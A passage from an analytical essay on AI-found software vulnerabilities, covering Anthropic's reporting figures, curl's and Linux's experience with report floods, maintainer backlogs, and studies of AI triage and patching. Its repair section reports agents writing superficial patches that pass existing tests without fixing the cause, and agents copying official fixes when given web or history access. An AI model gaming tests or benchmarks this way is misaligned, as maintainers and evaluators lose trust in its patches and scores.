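Echo, a company that secures software supply chains, objects that the 1,900 findings reviewed by May were probably not a random sample, so the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates. The dashboard supports this, since Anthropic says it prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity findings. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates by November. If half of the others were real, the precision of the whole set would be about 57%. This figure is hypothetical, but nothing Anthropic has published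 rules it out.

Anthropic also defines "real" generously. It counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, it lies outside the project's threat model. Anthropic explains that the firms judge findings before the maintainer has seen the report. It warns that the true-positive rate is only one proxy for impact and that the number of patches is a more reliable one, though patches are slow to appear.

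In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the rate with Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In September the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates, so Garrity doubted the 91.4% precision Anthropic then claimed. By November it listed 217 as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Garrity questioned the 94.2% figure as well.

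These counts are weaker evidence against the precision figure than they seem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's findings, so a duplicate can be a real bug. A withdrawal may mean that Anthropic retracted the finding, or that someone edited the entry and gave it a new identifier. Even if all 419 withdrawn findings were false, they would make up less than 6% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. The number of fixes is low mostly because fixes arrive slowly.

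Garrity's counts are more informative about wasted effort. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings, partly because many duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had received more than one report of some bugs, and someone had to work out that two long reports described the same mistake. A precision figure that counts duplicates as successes leaves out this work.

### Overstated severity

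Models get a bug's severity wrong much more often than they report bugs that don't exist. A wrong severity rating can waste almost as much effort as a false finding, because maintainers who don't have time to review every report will start with those rated most serious.

Help Net Security describes 27 of Mythos Preview's findings that had received CVE numbers by late May. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but maintainers and independent assessors later confirmed only one of those ratings. Fourteen of the 27 severity ratings were wrong, with thirteen too high and one too low.

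One of the eight was in Temporal Server, which runs long multi-step jobs and keeps different users' jobs apart in "namespaces". According to Mythos's report, an attacker could control jobs in other namespaces. The maintainers scored the flaw's severity at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would first need a namespace that already held a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only jobs they already knew about. Another was in MinIO, a data storage system. Mythos rated it critical, an outside firm high, and MinIO medium, because an attack required the system's own root credential and allowed only reading. Both flaws were real, but the model underestimated how much access an attacker would already need.

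Larger samples give similar results. Garrity reports that among findings with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports on 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical.

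Human reporters exaggerate as well. Stenberg says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. Maintainers have long known to discount a reporter's rating, and they can do the same with a model's, but they still have to rate the problem themselves.

### What happened at curl

Stenberg has published figures for years on how curl's maintainers judged the reports they received, an unusually long record. In April 2019 the project began paying a reward, or bounty, for each confirmed vulnerability. It received 477 reports in the first five and a half years. Of these, 15% described a vulnerability, 19% described an ordinary bug, and 65% described neither. Most reports were false long before AI became good at writing them, but reviewers could dismiss the worst in a few minutes.

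In 2025 the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By the middle of the year, about a fifth of reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", obviously machine-written reports of problems that did not exist. Slop explains only part of the fall, because if the other reports had been as good as before, the confirmed share would have dropped only from 15% to about 12%. Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many people whose reports looked human-written. Earlier researchers may also have found most of the easy flaws already.

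Curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send made-up reports. It was probably an extreme case. The reporting platform HackerOne told the project that other open-source bounty programmes, such as Ruby's and Node's, had seen no comparable increase.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that from March, curl received reports at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all involved AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. Ending curl's bounty may have driven away people who were only after money. But in an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Curl's bounty can't explain the trend in those projects, so better models are probably the main cause.

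The Mythos report arrived in May and listed five findings that the model had labelled "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the curl team accepted one after several hours' work. Three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty flaws that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and almost all of those findings were correct.

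Something similar happened the following month, when an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's, and listed 22 issues. By 12 June the curl project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers found that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

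| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 477 bounty reports, from 2019 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2025 | below 5% | not given | not given |
| 2026, before the OSS Scanner reports | about 15% | about 43% | about 40% |
| 45 OSS Scanner findings, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

Of those 45 findings, 91% were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The higher figure is close to what Anthropic's reviewers report across all projects. Anthropic and its critics therefore disagree largely about what should count as a finding, and much less about whether the models report problems that don't exist. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too readily classified bugs as vulnerabilities.

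Curl is a hard test because years of checking have left few serious flaws to find. The scanner itself rated 44 of the 45 findings low, whereas the October sample that did so well contained only high and critical findings. Low-rated findings are more likely to be counted as false.

AI reports can be valuable even when only a small share are confirmed. In September, an Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Curl could keep using memory after freeing it, which in rare conditions would let a malicious server run its own code on the user's computer. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release was also due to fix 21 other vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities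 in 2026, compared with about twelve a year when Stenberg reviewed the bounty's early record.

### When a real bug is not a vulnerability

The 36 ordinary bugs show why judgement may still be needed even with better models. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to gain something they should not have, which depends on the project's threat model.

Much of curl's code forms a library, and the programs that use it choose its settings. Stenberg complains that AI models now come up with strange combinations of settings that no real application would use, but that make the library misbehave. The misbehaviour is genuine, and a machine can reproduce it. But an attacker who could choose an application's settings would usually control the application already, so the bug would give them nothing new.

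Whether a finding is false can also depend on the documentation. If curl's manual warns that a function is unsafe with certain input and a programmer ignores the warning, the flaw is in their program, not in curl. A model that reads only the code will see an unsafe function. One that also reads the manual might still report it, since it is seldom clear from a manual which warnings mark the limits of what the project promises.

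Machine confirmation helps less with curl than with many other C programs. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026. Most of the others presumably involved breaking rules specific to curl or its protocols, and AddressSanitizer does not check those rules.

The line between an ordinary bug and a vulnerability also changes over time. Under the strain of so many reports, curl has raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of November's ordinary bugs might have received CVE numbers a year earlier. A project can't set its requirements as high as it likes, because the CVE Program has an appeals process, and someone else can assign a number if the maintainers refuse.

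Models may have a better chance of applying a project's assumptions if the project writes them down. Maintainers who enrol in OSS Scanner can specify which inputs it should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity, and a second model might then filter out some of the misclassified bugs. Someone who knows the project still has to decide what to specify. Even with correct labels, the November reports would have taken curl's maintainers considerable work. Of the 45 reports, 41 described something worth fixing. Most of the suggested patches needed further human work, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

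## Where reports pile up

Premise 3 is that the supply of human judgement grows slowly, though the rate depends on who does the judging. A volunteer project, a browser company and a bank may receive the same kind of finding but have very different numbers of people to deal with it.

The opening argument measured a team's workload in hours, but the backlog can also be counted in findings. If *a* findings arrive each day and people close *c* of them, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* a day. A project that receives twelve findings a day and closes ten will have 730 open after a year, even though it closes five out of every six.

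Reordering the queue doesn't change this. A team that starts with the most serious findings makes better use of its time but leaves just as many waiting. Starting with the easiest raises *c* only until the easy ones run out. The backlog shrinks only if fewer findings arrive or people close more of them.

### Twenty-five reports a day, one and a half repairs

Anthropic's reports to open-source projects are the best-documented case, because the company publishes how many findings have reached each stage. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them. The security company Tuskira put the reporting period at about nine weeks, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Over that period, *a* was about 25 findings a day and *c* about 1.5 patches a day, so the backlog grew by nearly 24 findings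 a day. At 1.5 patches a day, maintainers would need about 2.7 years to clear the remaining 1,499 findings, even if no more arrived.

But the May figures alone can't show whether maintainers had too much work or just hadn't finished it yet, because most reports in a new queue will still be unfixed. If every repair took exactly 90 days, even maintainers with plenty of time would have finished none after nine weeks.

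Ordinary delay is unlikely to explain most of the backlog. Between 22 May and 2 November, the totals rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. Maintainers were patching twice as fast as in the spring, but the backlog still grew by about 18 reports a day. By November, the 1,596 reports counted in May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches known by then had been for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. Some of them were probably duplicates, so the true share may be lower.

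### From candidate to installed patch

The May counts come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard, and the November ones from Anthropic's latest update:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
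| Reported to maintainers without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

The biggest pile is unconfirmed findings. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day, while the outside firms reviewed about 27. The number that no firm had reviewed rose from about 21,100 to 31,600. Even if the models stopped searching, the firms would need more than three years to review those at their recent pace. Many candidates may be false, since the total includes every distinct crash or suspicion.

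Confirmed findings also wait to be reported. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the other 4,100 or so will be bugs that somebody else had already reported. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

Part of this delay is deliberate. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Slower reporting shortens the maintainers' queue, but unreported flaws stay in the software, where somebody else may find them.

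Anthropic has avoided some of the wait by skipping the outside review. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers had received by November came without it. Maintainers then have to confirm these findings themselves, though one who knows the code may do it faster than an outsider. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic intends its OSS Scanner for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more. Projects can pause the reports, and unreviewed findings have no fixed publication deadline. These precautions are sensible, but they make the service least suitable for the projects with the worst backlogs.

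Once a report arrives, the slow part is usually the repair. Tuskira found that in the spring the median maintainer acknowledged a report within about five hours. Anthropic reported that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs that had already been patched, so it leaves out the slowest repairs. At curl, by contrast, Stenberg found that assessing a report took hours or days and fixing the bug was quick. But most reports to curl need no security patch, whereas a serious flaw may need a careful redesign that doesn't break other programs.

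Maintainers may also be falling behind on reading reports. They had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports by May and only 71% by November. But they had not had long to answer some of the newest reports, and maintainers who receive reports in bulk may not bother to answer each one.

A finished fix still has to be released. Linux developers test each new version of the kernel through release candidates, each of which should contain fewer changes than the last. In the spring, Torvalds complained that developers were sending in trivial AI-prompted fixes too late in this cycle, according to Punto Informatico's *AI inonda kernel Linux di correzioni inutili, Torvalds si arrabbia*. He told them to hold non-critical fixes for old problems until the next version. Fixing shared code can require many extra releases. According to Tuskira, one flaw in ImageMagick, an image-processing tool, can affect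 eighteen or more packaged variants.

Installation adds another delay, because companies first test whether a patch breaks anything, for instance by rejecting input that the old version accepted. Tuskira estimates that this testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, and longer for embedded devices or cryptographic code. It estimates that three to five months pass between the private report and a fix running on a company's machines. Tuskira sells help with deciding what to patch first, so it has an interest in long estimates. But Anthropic also warns that "patched" on its dashboard doesn't mean widely installed.

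The wait for users to install a patch may be the most dangerous, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team calls this model reasonable but imperfect.

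### What the patch count leaves out

Some observers doubted that the low patch count was accurate. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "weird" and suspected a problem with the data. There are several reasons to think that maintainers have fixed more vulnerabilities than the dashboard shows.

First, maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic uses Claude to search for these patches, but expects to miss some.

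Second, many reports are recent. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. In May, most reports were still within that period, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. By November, this was a weaker explanation for the older reports, but it still applied to any sent since early August.

Third, someone else may have fixed the flaw first. Anthropic counts a finding as patched only if the patch arrived after its report. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noticed several entries where the patch seemed to come before the report. He also described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such fixes protect users just as well, but the total may not include them.

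Finally, a maintainer can close a report without patching anything, for example because it is false or a duplicate. Since 1.5 a day is only the rate of repair, the true *c* must be higher. Anthropic doesn't publish a count of all closed reports, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much higher.

Critics have also relied on a count that leaves out many fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concluded from the ledger's count of fixes, which had barely risen between September and November, that repair had almost stopped. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that the ledger's 217 fixes included only findings marked "fixed". The dashboard's 629 included every reported flaw for which the maintainer had released a fix, whether or not the maintainer had answered Anthropic.

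Even the larger figure is only 12% of the reports. If Anthropic had missed as many patches as it found, the share would still be about a quarter. The undercount makes the backlog look larger than it is, but it would have to be far greater than that to account for the whole backlog.

### Linux, Node.js and Firefox

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle reports to the Linux kernel's private security list, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, around ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. The earlier increase had been AI slop, but most of the new reports were correct. The team had to bring in more maintainers to cope.

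The list also began receiving duplicates every day, which had never happened before. By May, Torvalds was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. People were running the same AI tools on the same code and finding the same bugs. Because the list was private, they couldn't see that others had already reported them.

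Under new rules, Linux therefore handles bugs found with AI in public, with no period of confidentiality, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). Finders can then check for earlier reports, which should reduce *a*. Attackers can read the reports too, but Torvalds argues that a bug found by AI is hardly secret, since others can find it the same way. Since 26 October, curl has likewise accepted reports of low- and medium-severity bugs only in public.

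Linux has many more contributors than most open-source projects. A single release candidate in August contained more than 400 fixes from over 230 people, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). But Torvalds and a small number of maintainers do much of the work of deciding which fixes matter, according to Punto Informatico. Adding patch writers can even lengthen the queue for those maintainers. In September, kernel maintainers were still calling themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*.

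Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. One of its triagers, in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), describes receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI, with three to five duplicates. At half an hour each, the least that Stenberg allows for one person at curl, these would take 10 to 20 hours a week. Other people also triage reports for the project.

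Much of this triager's work is explaining, often to an AI, that the reported behaviour is outside the project's threat model. Rejecting a report can take several rounds, because some reporters keep escalating until they get a different answer. The triager uses an AI agent to help write the replies. After accepting some reports that turned out to be wrong, the triager now demands much stronger evidence. This keeps the queue moving but makes the project more likely to reject a real vulnerability.

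A paid team that controls the search can find and fix bugs in large numbers, as Mozilla has with Firefox. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in an April release of Firefox, and that Google's Chrome team found and fixed 1,072 bugs in June.

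Mozilla and Google can decide how much of their own code to search and when, and they can move engineers from other work if the search finds more flaws than expected. A volunteer maintainer can't control how many reports arrive or how many colleagues there are to handle them. The Firefox figures show that a well-staffed team can repair hundreds of flaws for one release, but they don't show whether the team has a backlog, because they count only the flaws that Mozilla repaired.

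Other companies have also repaired their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning and repair tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says patching was faster than in open source largely because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to rely on volunteers or coordinate disclosure. It doesn't say how many customers took part or how many flaws they left open.

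Patch rates may depend on how well reports are checked, as well as on ownership. Cornelißen runs KIberschutz, a small AI-assisted search of open-source projects, and says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That is eight findings per project, almost the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5. Cornelißen attributes the difference in results to checking every finding before reporting it and including a reproducible demonstration. Anthropic's unreviewed reports may therefore partly explain its low patch rate. But the two programmes probably chose different projects, and many of Anthropic's also have to handle reports from other finders.

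### Hiring people, and shortening deadlines

Organisations with money can raise *c* by hiring. Hendrix and Faler cite a CNBC report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs Mythos found. A bank mostly needs people to test and install fixes, and it can hire them faster than an open-source project can train someone to judge whether an odd behaviour is a vulnerability. Patching faster also has risks. Hendrix and Faler link a run of outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations to rushed patching, though several outages in one week are weak evidence of a common cause.

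Open-source projects have received much less help. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers triage and repair flaws, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Assuming an engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about 83 engineers for one year, shared among all the projects that need them. The Atlantic Council wants the AI companies to provide more direct support and show restraint in using open-source projects as a testing ground.

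Those who find flaws are also giving maintainers less time to fix them. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Both say long secrecy makes less sense now that someone else is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and says that negotiating with suppliers over each one is becoming unmanageable.

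A deadline can raise *c* if it persuades a company to spend more on repairs. Otherwise, it mostly changes the order in which bugs are fixed. Some suppliers told Project Zero that they might have to fix its bugs before more severe ones from other finders. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, fears that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up", which would lower *c*. Some maintainers already miss the 90-day deadline. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix serious bugs that had passed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

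Premise 3 therefore holds for the firms that confirm Anthropic's findings and for many of the open-source projects that receive them. It is much weaker for organisations that search their own code and can pay for the repairs, such as Mozilla. For most of Anthropic's partners, there is too little evidence to say. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives the number of flaws that partners found, 129,000, but not the number repaired.

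Linux has started to catch up in at least one area. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* reports that in November the maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small add-on programs, told Torvalds that fixes there were outpacing new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point, but said AI had driven many of the recent fixes. The rate of repair may therefore depend less on the number of people than premise 3 assumes.

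## Can AI also do the triage and the repairs?

The models that add findings to the queue might also help people work through it. If AI could judge findings, each one would take less human time, which would weaken premise 2. If it could also write the fixes, the slow growth in the number of reviewers would matter less, which would weaken premise 3.

### Filtering alarms at Tencent

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs its own static analyser on every change to its advertising software, and developers check each alarm by hand. A check takes about ten minutes, and a second reviewer repeats it whenever the first calls an alarm false. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could take over some of this work. They used 433 alarms that reviewers had already judged, 105 of them real bugs and 328 false. The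 alarms covered three kinds of mistake: following a pointer that points to nothing, going past the end of a buffer, and dividing by zero.

Simply asking a model worked badly. Claude Opus 4 dismissed only 26% of the false alarms, along with 17% of the real bugs. The best method, LLM4PFA, first uses conventional static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspect line. An agent then reads the surrounding code and works out whether those conditions can all hold at once. In the picture viewer, an alarm about the copy into the buffer would be false if an earlier function had rejected every comment of the wrong length.

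The researchers tried LLM4PFA with four models, asking each three times per alarm and taking the majority answer:

| Model | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |

With Claude Opus 4, reviewers would have had about 112 alarms to check instead of 433, cutting one round of checking from 72 hours to 19. At 12 cents an alarm, the filter would have cost about $52. It would also have thrown away 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues say companies expect to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and none of the four models did. They therefore suggest replacing only one of Tencent's two rounds of review. Even when a person makes the decision, the models' written explanations cut a check from about ten minutes to three.

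Du also led the earlier work that introduced LLM4PFA, so an independent test would be more convincing. The researchers left out alarms where some of the surrounding code was missing, and the models did worst on long functions with many conditions. But all four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

### What a filter throws away

A stricter filter usually lets through fewer false alarms, each of which takes a reviewer some minutes to check. It also usually discards more real flaws, which then stay in the software with nobody looking for them any more.

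In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (2026), Sun, Yao and colleagues measured this trade-off on two deliberately vulnerable teaching websites. A conventional scanner sent test attacks to the sites and raised 91 alarms, 70 of them real. The researchers then sent each request again and had a language model, GLM-4, judge the response. With their best instructions, the model dismissed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also 16 of the 70 real flaws.

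Most of the real flaws that were wrongly dismissed involved SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a web form. A database error in the response may mean that the attack worked or only that the site rejected unusual input, and the text of the response looks much the same in either case. GLM-4 dismissed 10 of the 12 false alarms of this type, but also 13 of the 18 real flaws. For two other types of attack, it kept every real flaw but removed no false alarms.

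Grouping alarms worsened the trade-off between removing false alarms and keeping real flaws. Scanners often combine similar alarms to shorten the list, and here the 91 alarms became about 30 groups. All 21 false alarms were in five groups that also contained real flaws, so rejecting any of those groups discarded both. The best grouped setting removed 9 false alarms and lost 25 real flaws. These figures are rough because the test had only 21 false alarms, but the problem with grouping would arise with any model.

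If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, Tencent's filter would save reviewers about four hours for each real bug it discarded, while the website filter would save them about 15 minutes. One reason for the difference is that three-quarters of Tencent's alarms were false, compared with less than a quarter of the scanner's.

This matters for the best AI systems because most of their findings are real. Outside firms confirm about 94% of the Anthropic findings they review. If LLM4PFA performed as well on 1,000 such findings as it did at Tencent, it would remove 56 of the 60 false ones and about 113 of the 940 real ones. A project could move the doubtful findings to the back of the queue instead of deleting them, but if the queue never empties, nobody may ever review them. Such filters are therefore most useful for tools that report many false findings. For more accurate tools, the remaining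 triage is mostly identifying duplicates, judging severity and checking findings against the threat model.

With Anthropic's OSS Scanner, only the model does this triage before reports reach the maintainer. Maintainers enrol by submitting a file that describes their project and a test environment with no internet access. They receive periodic reports with an explanation of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and sometimes a proposed fix. Anthropic accepts that the severity or threat model in a report can be wrong, according to Help Net Security.

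Even removing duplicates has gone wrong. By early October Anthropic had sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). In November, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, its dashboard showed only about 3,200. If the two figures count the same thing, roughly a third of those reports should never have reached a maintainer.

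Human review before a report is sent may also make a patch more likely. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SoK*, a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerabilities, that projects had patched 25% of the Anthropic reports that security firms had checked, and 5% of those sent directly. But the firms concentrate on the most serious findings, which maintainers would probably fix first anyway.

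### How an agent writes a patch

A repair agent starts with a description of the flaw, the source code and usually an input that triggers the failure. It looks for the faulty code, edits it and rebuilds the program. It then tries the failing input again and runs the project's existing tests. If the program still crashes or a test fails, the agent revises the patch. Once everything passes, it hands over the patch.

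A repair can pass both checks and still leave the flaw in place or break another feature. Suppose the agent repairing the picture viewer has only the doctored picture with a length of 4,000. It adds a line that rejects any length above 256. The crash stops and ordinary pictures still open, but a file with a length of −1 gets through as before. Alternatively, the agent could make the viewer ignore comments. That removes the overflow, but photographers' captions no longer appear, and the existing tests still pass if none of them uses a picture with a comment.

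Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a real bug in the programming language PHP. PHP's `range` function, which produces a list of numbers or letters, crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])` because it wrongly treated a mixture of types as text. One plausible patch raises an error unless both values are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but breaks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP deliberately allows. PHP's developers instead corrected the faulty type check and added a test that the second call still worked.

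The researchers used tests like that one to check patches for 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. The agent never saw the tests, which the projects' developers had written to accompany their fixes. A patch counted as stopping the crash only if the patched program ran the failing input ten times without crashing.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
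|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 of the 112 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they caught few of these failures.

A developer's test can also be too strict, rejecting a safe patch because it returns a different error from the one the maintainers chose. So the share of secure patches was probably higher than 61%, and that figure is a better guide to how many patches a maintainer could accept without changes. Some published scores for AI repair are too high. Le and colleagues found agents copying the official fix when they had access to the web or the project's full history.

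*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) suggests that agents tend to write superficial patches, which silence the failure without fixing its cause, when they lack strong evidence of where a bug originates. Its repair agent, Kumushi, first runs the program to collect this evidence, then ranks the code most likely to be at fault. On 178 flaws in C and C++ code, Kumushi clearly beat earlier specialised agents but only matched a leading commercial coding agent.

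People write incomplete fixes too. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. The failure rate in Le and colleagues' test was much higher, at a third of crash-stopping patches, but those failures included changes in behaviour unrelated to security.

A second model could check the first one's patches. In one benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on 85% of fixes for known vulnerabilities. Such a judge would catch some bad patches, but it disagrees with the human too often for a project to release patches based on its approval alone. A formal proof could cover inputs that the tests miss, provided someone has stated the right property to prove.

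### From a contest to everyday use

Automated repair had its first big public trial in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, the teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11.

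The contest showed that the whole process could run cheaply and without people. But the organisers chose the programs, prepared them for automatic testing and decided what counted as a successful patch. In ordinary projects the maintainer decides, which is a harder test. Two months after the contest, maintainers of open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's repair agent CodeMender, by Lbath and colleagues' count.

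In 2026 AI companies began selling repair as a service. Claude Security scans a customer's code, checks its findings and prepares each patch on a separate branch, a copy of the code where the customer can inspect the changes. Anthropic promises in *Claude Security* that nothing ships without the customer's approval. Customers patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks, which shows that owners will use such patches in large numbers.

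They don't show how many of the patches were good. Anthropic says customers used Opus 4.7, the same model that Le and colleagues tested. If a third of the patches had the same weakness, nearly 700 would have stopped a symptom without doing what the developers wanted. The customers' review should have caught some of these. The model is also out of date, since Anthropic added the stronger Mythos 5 to the service in August, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

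OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the Defense Factory, a system that automates more of the process and grew out of a security drive inside the company. The system merges duplicate findings, tests whether an attacker could exploit them and works out who owns the code. It then sends tested patches to reviewers and checks the fixes again after deployment. Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of its fixes had to be rolled back, which they rate as equal to expert work.

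That is the best published result for automated repair, but a rollback rate measures only how often patches break something people notice. If a patch only partly fixes the original flaw, as in the viewer that still accepts −1, everything appears to work and nobody rolls it back. Retesting helps only if it tries inputs other than the one that first revealed the flaw.

Outside a company's own code, progress is slower. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme for open-source projects, a human engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November, projects had fixed 24% of the programme's 2,118 reports, according to Lbath and colleagues, almost the same share as for Anthropic's human-reviewed reports. But maintainers merged 69% of the patches the programme offered. Ready-made patches therefore seem to help a good deal, though the programme may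 have written them mainly for the easier bugs.

If AI had greatly increased repair capacity, fixes might arrive sooner. Lbath and colleagues found little sign of this in the records of the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software suppliers. The median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. But a steady time would still suggest greater capacity if suppliers are now fixing far more flaws, as Oracle and Microsoft are. Chrome's team also fixes flaws faster when the outside report credits an AI system, taking 16 to 26 days compared with 36 to 45 for outside reports in general.

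### The cost of patching in a hurry

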